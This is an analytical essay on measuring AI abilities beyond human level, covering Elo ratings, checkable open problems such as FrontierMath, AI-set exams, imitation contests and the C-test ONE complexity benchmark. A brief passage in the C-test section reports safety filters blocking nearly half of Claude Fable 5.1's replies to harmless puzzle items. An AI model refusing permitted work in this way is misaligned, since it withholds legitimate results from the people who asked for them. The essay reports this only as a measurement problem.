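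Researchers can avoid the extra anchors by deciding in advance which tests belong to which ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The same two models could then anchor every scale, if their scores differ on each one. GPT-4 and GPT-5 could not anchor a scale of long-term memory storage, because both scored zero and a difference of zero cannot define a unit.

Separate scales also need more data, because each relies on fewer tests, and those tests can saturate just as the tests behind a single index do. It is unclear how many scales there should be. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60, partly because they used different rules for deciding which factors to keep. Scales derived from existing tests would also leave out any ability those tests do not cover, such as communicating with animals.

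## Can contests and checkable problems replace the human judge?

Chess programs have been stronger than any person for about two decades, yet testers can still tell which of two programs is better by having them play each other. Nobody has to judge the moves, because the rules determine who wins. Outside games, the nearest equivalent is a problem whose solution is easy to check, such as some open problems in mathematics.

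### Chess ratings above human level

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the standard rating system. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. The share of the points that player A can expect against player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The Elo rating formula is the logistic curve of item response theory, with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should get 1 / (1 + 1/10), or 91%, of the game points, and a player rated 800 above should get 1 / (1 + 1/100), or 99%.

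A grandmaster rated 2,800 would expect to score 1 point in 100 games against an engine rated 3,600, and about 0.3 points against one rated 3,800. Those results are too similar to separate the engines. If the two engines play 100 games against each other, the stronger one should score about 76 points, which leaves little doubt about which is stronger. Engines of intermediate strength link the strongest engines to the human range. If an engine scores 91% against grandmasters and a stronger engine scores 91% against it, the stronger engine is 800 rating points above the grandmasters, even if it never plays one.

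The ratings still need a zero point, which the early lists set by comparison with human players. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Swedish association SSDF lowered its whole list several times between 1985 and 1989, then by 100 points in 2000 because the top computers' ratings were too high compared with humans. Neuhäusler reports in *Question to the members of the ranking lists* that the 2000 calibration used 115 games between people and machines. The later CCRL list took its level from 14 engines on the SSDF list. Banks announced in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction* that CCRL was lowering every rating by 100 points to come closer to other lists. One tester suggested giving the top engine a rating of 0 and dropping the comparison with people. None of these changes affects predictions for games between two engines on the same list.

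A disagreement about the size of a rating point is more serious. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that games between engines exaggerate the rating differences that would appear against people, because engines share the same main strengths. A slightly better calculator regularly beats another calculator but gains less against an opponent who plays differently. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman suggested multiplying rating differences between engines by 0.75 to convert them to the human scale. In another forum thread, nimh's *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, the tester Kai Laskos used 0.70, with the two scales meeting at 2,800. An engine rated 3,600 would then have a human rating of 3,360, and a 2,800 player could expect almost 4 points from 100 games against it instead of 1. Laskos suspected that the factor had fallen to between 0.40 and 0.50 for improvements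 at the top. The size of a point above human level therefore remained uncertain, even though human games had anchored the scale.

Even rating lists made only from engine games can differ in their units. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman noted that two lists agreed near 3,500 but were 200 to 250 points apart for engines at the level of strong amateurs. He attributed the difference to the statistical programs used to produce the lists.

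### Draws and cycles

Draws compress the Elo scale. If a weaker engine can force a draw in half of its games and loses the rest, it scores 25%, which Elo's formula converts to a gap of 191 points. The gap can't grow beyond that, however much the stronger engine improves. In De Billoëz's *Real engine ELO* (2026), a discussion among testers, John Kominek compared two groups of engines from 324 different starting positions. The gap ranged from 84 to 245 points, depending on the position, and the normal starting position was the third worst at separating the groups.

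Kominek also found that separate ladders can put engines in the wrong order. He gave several versions of the engine Stockfish increasing amounts of search per move. The versions played one another at the lower settings, but each played only itself at the higher ones. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 climbed above 4,000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3,600 because these later versions could always secure a draw in some of the games. Version 15.1 would still easily beat version 10 in a direct match with equal search. Kominek proposes playing different versions against each other at every search setting.

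The Elo formula also assumes no cycles. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all at the same rate, Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts even games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of this assumption among Go programs and in human chess, and shows that adding near-copies of a player can distort the ratings. This matters for AI models because many of them are closely related.

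Cycles may be less of a problem among the strongest players. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, studied more than a billion online games between people. Cycles were most common at middling ratings, where most players are, and became rarer towards both ends. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern among computer-generated strategies for games such as Go and StarCraft, and compared it to a spinning top. This is encouraging for ranking very strong systems, although these studies cover games with fixed rules and a single aim.

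A consistent order does not guarantee that the distances between players add up. Suppose A takes 91% of the points from B, and B takes 91% from C. Elo's formula predicts that A will take 99% from C. If C forces enough draws to hold A to 91%, the order is still clear, but no three Elo ratings can reproduce all the results. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo scores can misrepresent even some simple games without cycles, and proposes an alternative that predicts real results better.

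### Where nobody can score the answer

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines testers in 1970 asking grandmasters to grade a chess engine's moves. This would have worked until the late 1990s, when engines began to win with moves that grandmasters thought were wrong. Manheim argues that most other fields still rely on this kind of expert grading, and that we can measure strongly superhuman ability only where systems compete or someone can check the outcome.

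A program that replaces the human judge must still be stronger than the players it assesses. When nimh used an engine to assess the accuracy of other players' moves, perfect play appeared to be less than 150 human rating points above the top engines of the time. Nimh attributed this to the grading engine being too weak to assess anything stronger than itself. Games between the engines do not have this limit.

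Manheim's main example is medical. Suppose experts label 1,000 scans and mark 100 as showing cancer, but another ten show cancers that no person can see. A system that copies the experts scores 100%, while one that finds all 110 cancers scores 99%, because the test counts its ten best diagnoses as errors. If those ten patients develop visible cancer a year later, anyone who follows up can correct the score. Manheim thinks this is unlikely to happen, but researchers could plan such follow-up from the start, and the test would then depend on the outcome instead of the experts' opinion.

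Treatment is harder to test. If a system recommends a drug that doctors consider dangerous, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether the system was right. A clinical trial could settle the question, but only if the doctors who approve trials took the recommendation seriously. Manheim also mentions self-driving cars. Accident rates can show that they are safer than human drivers, but because the cars obey speed limits, those rates do not show whether they could drive safely at speeds no human could handle.

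### Open problems as test items

Some mathematical problems are very hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. This conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to find it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, so accepting the result does not require a mathematician who can follow every step.

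The systems solved a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 40 years, but a solved open problem shows only that a system passed. As long as everyone has failed at a problem, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results. The first success still leaves a very wide range of possible difficulties, especially if the developer does not say how often the model tried. On a problem with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, a model at 174 would have a 95% chance of success if the difficulty were 144, and a 5% chance if it were 204. Twenty independent attempts would raise that 5% to a 62% chance of at least one success. One success each also does not show which of the two companies' systems is more capable.

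Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a test made entirely of such items. Professional mathematicians contribute problems that they or their colleagues have tried and failed to solve, and a computer program checks any proposed solution. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a rare kind of symmetry known as M23. Candidates are quick to check, but no known technique could produce a correct one. The test began with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026.

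The contributors sort the problems into four levels of significance, from moderately interesting results to breakthroughs. Significance differs from difficulty, because an important theorem can turn out to have a short proof. The contributors also guess how long the most suitable mathematician would need for an even chance of solving each problem, with guesses ranging from one week to ten years. Many warn that these guesses might be no better than noise.

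Once someone solves a problem, Epoch AI removes it from the benchmark because later systems could look up the answer. No second model is therefore given the same test under the same conditions, and Epoch AI says the benchmark will not produce a score for comparing models. The results can still show that AI has solved several problems at one level of significance and none at the next. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also describes the collection as a "denominator". A list fixed in advance shows how many problems AI has not solved, which is missing from headlines about the ones it has.

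A failure is harder to interpret than a success. Epoch AI aimed for problems with at least an 80% chance of having a solution that its program could check, so some may have no such solution. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because the checking programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough, according to the change log on its *FrontierMath* page. One of them, about knots, had been the example of a breakthrough at launch. The need for a checking program also favours problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at these.

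It can even be unclear whether a human or an AI solved a problem. In August, Epoch AI recorded the M23 problem as solved by humans, because the mathematicians could not clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. A day later it provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The team that found the matrix consisted of three people and Anthropic's Claude. In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

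### Exams written by AI

Testers could ask the AI to supply problems that people cannot solve, instead of searching for them themselves. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI*, a blog post from early 2026, proposes "AI's First Exam", in which an AI writes a test for humanity. Human experts must be unable to answer the questions, even with search engines and other AI models. The answers must be easy to verify and understand once revealed, and the AI must have the answer key. The blogger considers any system that can write such a test obviously superintelligent.

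The weakness of these three conditions is that hard problems with known answers are easy to make. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can choose a random password, publish its code and ask the world for the password. The question is practically impossible to answer and the answer is easy to verify, but writing the question takes no intelligence. The "Jewish problems", which examiners at Moscow State University used to keep out Jewish applicants, are a human example. Their solutions are short and elementary, but very hard to find under exam conditions. An examiner who had learned the solution did not need to be cleverer than the applicant.

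On 23 February 2026, the blogger added a rule that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the key. A reader suggested having a different AI, or a fresh copy of the same one, solve it instead. Either version rules out the password, since the examiner could not recover it either. Another reader proposed factoring a 2,048-bit number. Anyone who makes such a number by multiplying two primes knows its factors, but under the added rule the AI would have to find them from the product alone. Success would be impressive, but it might reflect vast computing power or one new algorithm more than general intelligence.

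The blogger gave an early version of the exam to two models, and both wrote questions that relied on hidden information. Gemini 3.1 Pro's question required one particular 20-word sentence with set initial letters, a set Scrabble score and a set sum of character codes. Other sentences would probably meet the same conditions, so the "right" answer was largely arbitrary. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a secret rule. When it wrote the answer key, the rule failed on the first word, and the model wrote that it could not be relied on as its own answer key.

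AI systems have since come much closer to passing. If one of them had set VP ≠ VNP as an exam question just before publishing its proof, it would have met at least the main conditions: experts had failed for decades, a program could check the answer, and the system had found it without an answer key. It is less clear whether people would find the proof easy to understand. But this would show superhuman performance in only one branch of mathematics, which isn't enough to support the blogger's conclusion that the system is far smarter than people in general. The blogger also accepts that the exam defines success but doesn't measure how close a failing system came.

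If AI systems set problems for one another, the results can show how far apart their abilities are. In 1535, the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with 19 models, each of which wrote 30 problems for the others. It used the logistic curve to estimate the models' abilities and the problems' difficulties together, with the rating of one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, fixed at 1,500. GPT-5.4 got the highest rating for solving, 2,268. This gap predicts that GPT-5.4 would have a 99% chance of solving a problem that Grok solves half the time.

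About 39% of the valid problems were solved by every model that tried them, so they did not distinguish between those models. But stronger models wrote harder problems. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of the other problems. The range of this kind of test can extend upward as its participants improve, as the range of a chess rating list does.

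However, it needs a referee. When the models disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided whether the problem was valid and which answer was correct. Xu and colleagues repeated this step on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed on whether to keep or exclude the problem in 97.5% of cases. But the two models are of similar strength, and both might reject a correct answer from a far stronger one. The experts who label scans can make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest moving from final answers to proofs, which would help most if a program like Lean could check them.

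### Ranking systems by imitation

Another kind of contest needs no problems or referee. In the Turing test, a person talks to a hidden partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) generalises this into a "Turing ordering" of any two systems, A and B. B talks to a hidden partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or A pretending to be B. A ranks at least as high as B if B guesses correctly no more than 1/2 + ε of the time, where ε is a small allowance. A ranks strictly higher if B also fails to pass for A when A is the judge. The idea is that A can then do everything B can do, as far as B can tell, but B can't do everything A can do.

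Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, examined whether this produces a consistent order. If A can imitate B and B can imitate C, it seems that A should be able to imitate C. They could prove this only under extra assumptions, including that B, when acting as judge, sometimes asks its partner to imitate C. The allowance for A against C is then:

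ε = α / ζ + β + γ + δ

Here α is B's advantage over guessing when it judges A, and β is C's advantage when it judges B. ζ is how often B asks for the imitation of C and then judges as C would, while γ and δ allow for imperfections. Suppose α and β are both 0.02, ζ is 0.1, and γ and δ are zero. Then ε is 0.22, so even though both imitations are near-perfect, C might still recognise A as an impostor often enough to be right 72% of the time.

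In an experiment with nine language models and 2,160 conversations, the relation was just under 60% transitive when ε was zero. Chance explains part of this. Each estimate used 50 to 80 conversations, and even if the judge had no real advantage, luck would put its success rate above 50% almost half the time. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore also averaged each model's results over all opponents:

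| Model | Success at fooling others | Success as judge | Average | Rank on Artificial Analysis's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% | 77% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 77% | 75% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 73% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 57% | 66% | 6 |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% | 45% | 9 |

The averages broadly match the benchmark ranking, which is remarkable for a test with no set questions. But GPT-5.4, the best imitator, was barely better than chance as a judge. Under the strict definition, a system that cannot recognise its own copies ranks no higher than any impostor that fools it, however capable it is otherwise.

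Imitation also depends on style and familiarity. The judges asked about identity, style or similar matters in about 89% of conversations, and only 7% contained questions of substance without any of these. When Mitropolsky and colleagues banned such cues, most results they tested remained stable, but some changed, especially with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. If all copies of a system knew a secret password, even a far more intelligent system that didn't know it could not pass for one of them. Letting the imitator question a copy first solves that problem. Doing so made Gemini's imitation of Claude almost perfect but made some other imitations worse.

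For systems far above the present ones, the judge's limits matter most. Claude's success at detecting Gemini rose from 40% after one exchange to 90% after three or more, whereas the small model Ministral 8B was fooled almost every time, however long it talked. Two systems that both fool every current model would tie in all these contests, even if one were far ahead of the other. They would have to judge each other, as two chess engines do. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) studies a related test as a training method, in which a student model has to give answers that a teacher model cannot distinguish from its own. Matching the teacher is enough to succeed, and a visibly better answer could reveal that it came from the student.

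## Can an AI model set the difficulty of problems that no system has solved?

Testers normally infer a problem's difficulty from who solves it, so they cannot rate a problem that no one has solved. Puzzles built from a hidden rule can avoid this limit, because whoever writes the rule knows the answer before anyone attempts the puzzle and can measure how long the rule is and how much work it takes to carry out. These measurements require a language to write the rule in and a machine to run it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) presents a test in which a small language model supplies both.

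### Measuring a rule in bits

The idea behind the test is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of a sequence x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it:

K_U(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a computer that can run any program, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and U(p) is what p prints. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a very short program prints them. For a list of a million coin flip results, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list that prints it.

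The computer U is the reference machine. Any such machine can simulate any other by running a translator program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a translator. That hardly matters for a sequence of a billion terms, but for a puzzle of a few dozen terms the translator can be longer than the rule, and which puzzles count as complicated then depends on the choice of machine. For example, a program that lists the chemical elements in order needs only a few bits on a machine with the periodic table built in, but has to include the whole list on a machine without it.

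No general method can compute K. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, including any that are still running, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. The shortest program anyone has found gives only an upper bound on K.

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published work that leads to a more practical measure, which also counts running time:

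Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) : U(p) = x }

The new term τ(p) is the number of steps the program takes. Its logarithm comes from the length of a blind search. A search that runs all programs in parallel, giving more time to short ones, finds a program of length ℓ within about 2^ℓ × τ steps. If the program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, the search takes up to about 2³⁰ (a billion) steps, and Kt is 30. Each additional bit doubles the search time. Kt can be computed in principle, because the search can drop any program that has already run too long to beat the best one found.

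Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity to define intelligence itself in 2007. Their "universal intelligence" of an agent π is a weighted sum of its results in all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. Simpler environments count more: one with a complexity of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one with 20 bits. The measure needs no human norms and has no ceiling at human level. But nobody can calculate it, because it includes infinitely many environments and relies on K, which is uncomputable. The measure also depends on the reference machine. If the machine had a built-in instruction for chess, chess would be a very simple environment, and the same chess program would rank higher.

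### Two measures that misjudge known systems

Such definitions are attractive partly because they are stable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) observed that even two consecutive editions of the same AI contest do not give comparable results. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, added that the psychological tests in use either lacked a mathematical foundation or did not apply to every kind of test-taker, and that most had both problems.

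Practical versions of the theory can still be flawed, and test-takers of known ability can reveal the flaws. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a simple learning program the same complexity-based test, which involved collecting rewards in small artificial environments. The program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The people did not clearly outscore it. Because people are clearly more intelligent than this program, the result is evidence against the test as a measure of intelligence. A likely reason is that very simple environments give people little opportunity to use abilities that Q-learning lacks.

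A more recent test has a similar problem. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. They scored each model as follows:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂ / 10 + δ₃ρ₃ / 100

The variable ρ₁ is the share of answers that are correct formulas capturing a pattern, ρ₂ is the share that only list the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ is the share that print the sequence. The three δs lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the answers compress the sequences.

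| System | Real formulas | Positions listed | Printed | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

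King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* presents these results as evidence that leading models are still far from superintelligence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think newer models are worse than older ones at basic algorithmic reasoning but better on tests designed around people.

Another possible explanation is the scoring rule. A model that copies the sequence scores 0.008, while one that attempts a real formula and makes a mistake scores 0. GPT-4o mini could therefore outscore GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 just by copying. If a sequence has no pattern, copying is also about the best possible answer. The perfect score at the top of the scale is no more reliable as a calibration point, because the researchers' own method gets it by design.

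Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also tested the models on sequences of whole numbers. The models did much better on these, but the ranking excludes them because the models might have memorized well-known sequences in training. Hernández-Orallo, by contrast, thinks an intelligence test should measure knowledge too. He also objects that SuperARC uses a fixed list of sequences and doesn't check whether a sequence has more than one reasonable continuation. The second objection matters less when a model only has to reproduce the terms it sees.

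### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's own approach began in 1998 with the C-test, which he developed with Neus Minaya-Collado. A minimal computer generated sequences of letters, and they measured each sequence's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that produced it. They also required each item to be "unquestionable", meaning that no other program of similar length continues the sequence differently. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this requirement because the next letter could be c, if each letter appears one more time than the one before, or d, if every letter after the a appears twice.

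The minimal computer had no built-in knowledge of the world. Anyone familiar with English history can continue "William I, William II, Henry I", but the computer would need a program containing the whole list of kings. The new test, C-test ONE, therefore uses a language model as the reference machine and ordinary language, sometimes mixed with computer code, as the programming language.

The length of a hint p is now the model's surprise at reading it after the visible part of the sequence, x:

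c_M(p | x) = −Σ log₂ P_M(pᵢ | x, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁)

P_M is the probability that the model M assigns to each token of the hint, given everything before it. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, so familiar phrases are cheap and unusual ones expensive. The difficulty of the item is then:

Kt_M = min { c_M(p | x) + log₂ τ_M(p, x) }

The minimum is over all hints that lead the model to the correct continuation, and τ_M is the number of tokens it processes to get there. If the visible terms are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the model needs no hint, and only the running time counts.

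The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a small reasoning model with downloadable weights. Hernández-Orallo repeated the work with its smaller relative Qwen3-8B and with Phi-4-reasoning, a model from another family that is about as large as Qwen3-14B. All three fit on a single modest graphics card in compressed form. A fourth model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the items and marks the answers.

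### One item from start to finish

Item 0123 began with a request to Gemini for a sequence about Michelin stars that requires three pieces of knowledge and no further operations. Gemini proposed alternating star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning "1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday". The star ratings repeat after three, the tastes after five and the days after seven.

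Validating the item required Gemini to produce the sequence again from the rule alone, in a fresh conversation. It reproduced all 70 terms each time. This step removes rules that are too vague or too hard to follow consistently.

The next step was to determine how many terms a test-taker must see before the rule is the only reasonable explanation. The shortest full statement of the rule took 131.5 bits. With Qwen3-14B, stating an exception such as "except the sixth term" takes at least 20.6 bits, so any rival within 20.6 bits of the rule makes the item questionable. After five terms, "repeat these five terms forever" took 138.9 bits, which was too close to the rule's 131.5. After 13 terms, which end just before the fifth taste, umami, the shortest rival took 165 bits, so the item became unquestionable.

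To certify the item, Qwen3-14B had to continue the sequence from these 13 terms by another 20, with as cheap a hint as possible:

| Hint | Cost (bits) | Tokens used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,820 | Failed |
| "basic tastes" | 30.8 | 3,723 | Failed |
| "5 basic tastes" | 31.6 | 1,184 | Succeeded |
| "The 5 basic tastes" | 39.5 | 3,136 | Succeeded |

In both failures, the model went back to sweet after the four tastes it had seen. The number 5 required less than one extra bit and was enough to make the model add umami. The base-2 logarithm of 1,184 is 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2, or 41.8 bits.

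Finally, twelve test models each saw the 13 terms without a hint and tried three times to give the next five. An attempt failed if any term was wrong. Fourteen of the 36 attempts were correct. The most common mistake was again to return to sweet, so the item mainly tested whether a model thought of a fifth taste.

### Results on items that models can solve

Gemini wrote 151 items, of which 107 were valid. The rest of the selection depended on the reference machine:

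| Reference machine | Unquestionable items | Certified items | Hardest certified item (bits) | Correlation of difficulty with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | 380 | −0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | 187 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | 190 | −0.53 |

The correlations combine the results of all twelve test models, which range from the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. With Qwen3-14B, they lie between −0.63 and −0.72 for each of the six strongest models, and at −0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rates fall steadily as the difficulty rises:

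| Difficulty (bits) | Items | Success rate of all twelve models | Success rate of the six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

This result is impressive because Qwen3-14B set these difficulties without using anyone's answers to the items, and because it is much weaker than the best models whose failures it predicted.

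Simpler measures come fairly close, however. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule correlates with success at −0.68, and the number of operations requested at −0.60. Leaving the running time out of the formula changes its correlation of −0.79 by only 0.01. Hernández-Orallo replies that rule length is informative only because the earlier steps have removed bad items, and that it works less well among the harder half, where its correlation with the success of the six strongest models is −0.31, compared with −0.48 for the difficulty in bits. With Phi-4-reasoning as the reference machine, rule length does much worse overall, at −0.36 compared with −0.72. He keeps the running time in the formula because he expects it to matter more in longer tasks.

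A model's ability, again defined as the difficulty at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, 140 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the ten test models that also have an ECI score, the ability and ECI rankings correlate at 0.76. C-test ONE therefore puts known systems in roughly the expected order, which the two earlier tests failed to do. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because it rests on only ten models, two of which are much weaker than the best.

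Some individual results are doubtful. Safety filters blocked 100 of Claude Fable 5.1's 213 replies, perhaps because the cryptic sequences looked like attempts to get around its safeguards. Its reported score, like Claude Fable 5's on Artificial Analysis's index, includes another model's answers, which in this case make up about two-fifths of the replies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nothing, so its results do not have this problem.

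Hernández-Orallo found that three of the 51 items have a better answer than the official one. In one of them, the visible words match the beginning of "Mary had a little lamb", and the test models sensibly continued the rhyme. Removing the three items strengthens the correlation from −0.79 to −0.84.

### Whether the bits form a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo treats the bits as units on a ratio scale, where a sequence that needs no hint and no noticeable work is at zero. If he is right, abilities measured with different reference machines should be proportional, like temperatures in kelvins and degrees Rankine, which both start at absolute zero.

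An appendix to the paper tests this with the twelve models. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs longer hints. Abilities measured with Phi-4-reasoning are about the same as with Qwen3-14B. The straight lines Hernández-Orallo fitted between the three sets of abilities missed zero by only 1 to 7 bits, which is within the margin of error. Without the two tiny models, whose abilities are close to zero on every machine, the data are still consistent with a common zero but rule out fewer alternatives.

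This supports the zero, but it cannot show that the steps are equal, because the check would also pass if we squared every ability. The abilities measured with Qwen3-8B would then be 2.13 times those measured with Qwen3-14B instead of 1.46 times, so they would still be proportional. But GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would be 3.4 times Claude Haiku 4.5's instead of 1.8 times.

The better argument for plain bits is that they have a meaning outside the test, as the size of a hint and the logarithm of a search time. Each extra bit should then double the work of finding the rule, but present models do not behave like that. GPT-5.6 Sol solves about half of the items near 160 bits, though a blind search for a hint that large could take 2¹⁶⁰ steps, or about 10⁴⁸, which is more than any computer can do. The model presumably finds and checks parts of the rule separately. Two halves of 80 bits each would take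 2 × 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁶⁰. This helps more on some items than on others, so an extra bit does not always mean the same amount of extra work.

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the philosopher and logician Samuel Alexander objects to all real-number scales of intelligence. He imagines a master agent that designs an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the one before but all less intelligent than the master agent. If every step adds at least one unit on a real-number scale, such as one in bits, the series must eventually overtake the master agent. The scale therefore rules out Alexander's example merely because of how real numbers work. He instead uses ordinal numbers, which continue beyond all the finite numbers. His objection concerns idealised agents with unlimited time, so it has little bearing on a comparison of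 two present models.

### The range above the strongest models

The most ambitious claim for C-test ONE is that it has a "supra-intelligence window", a range of valid items too hard for present models. For each model, the window starts where the fitted success rate falls below one-third and ends at the hardest certified item. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it depends heavily on the reference machine:

| Reference machine | Window for GPT-5.6 Sol (bits) |
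|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 190–380 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 178–187 |
| Qwen3-8B | None |

With Qwen3-8B, the fitted success rate would fall to one-third only at 283 bits, but the hardest certified item is at 190 bits. Qwen3-8B cannot certify the hardest items because it often fails to carry out a complicated rule even when it has the full text. The reference machine can be weaker than the test-takers, but it must be able to follow the rules they are supposed to discover.

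The wide window with Qwen3-14B contains only ten items:

| Difficulty (bits) | Success rate of all twelve models | Success rate of the six strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 3% | 6% |
| 303 | 0% | 0% |
| 303 | 0% | 0% |
| 255 | 0% | 0% |
| 242 | 31% | 61% |
| 237 | 39% | 78% |
| 213 | 0% | 0% |
| 202 | 11% | 11% |
| 201 | 19% | 39% |
| 192 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten items in this window on most of its attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate there runs from 3% to 56%, so the data do not establish that the rate is below one-third. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges this and calls the window sparse. Six of the ten items also lie in the window's lowest 52 bits.

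The items are clearly hard as a group, but the models' results give little support for their order. Among these ten, difficulty and success correlate at only about −0.2. No model solved the item at 192 bits, while the six strongest models usually solved those at 237 and 242. No model solved five of the items on any attempt, so the results can't show which of those five are harder. The claim that an item at 303 bits is harder than one at 213 therefore rests entirely on the reference machine. The method was supposed to rank problems that no system has solved, but so far no solver has confirmed that it ranks them correctly.

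One item with a difficulty of 303 bits lists the colours of snooker balls and adds a number to each: red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. For the fourth number, the rule multiplies 4 by the brown ball's value, also 4, and squares the product, 16, to get 256. It then adds 4 to the sum of the digits of 256, which is 13, and reverses the resulting 17 to get 71. If the reversed number is even, the rule also halves it. The test models saw 60 terms. Most continued the colours correctly, but none got the numbers right.

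Qwen3-14B certified this item only when it received Gemini's complete rule, which took 290 bits to state. Stating the rule in its most compact form to a model that has seen no terms takes 303 bits, so the 60 terms save only 13 bits. Across the battery, the average success rate is 22% on items where the visible terms save less than a tenth of the bits needed to state the rule, compared with 86% on items that Qwen3-14B can continue without a hint. Hernández-Orallo considers it the essence of a hard problem that the visible terms reveal little about the rule behind them. But if the terms revealed nothing about the rule, the item would be a password, and failing to guess a password is little evidence about intelligence. It is unclear how close the snooker item comes to that, since a more capable system might recognise digit sums and reversals where Qwen3-14B finds no pattern.

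### Errors in the cost of a rule

The published difficulties are upper bounds on the true difficulty for the reference machine, because the search covers only a few hints per item. In one item, the visible terms come from the names of the months written backwards. Qwen3-14B succeeded with the hint "Month names reversed", at 39.5 bits, but the search did not include the almost identical "Months reversed", at 38 bits. That 1.5-bit difference is negligible, but other errors may be much larger, because a short hint that nobody thought of could replace a whole paragraph of instructions.

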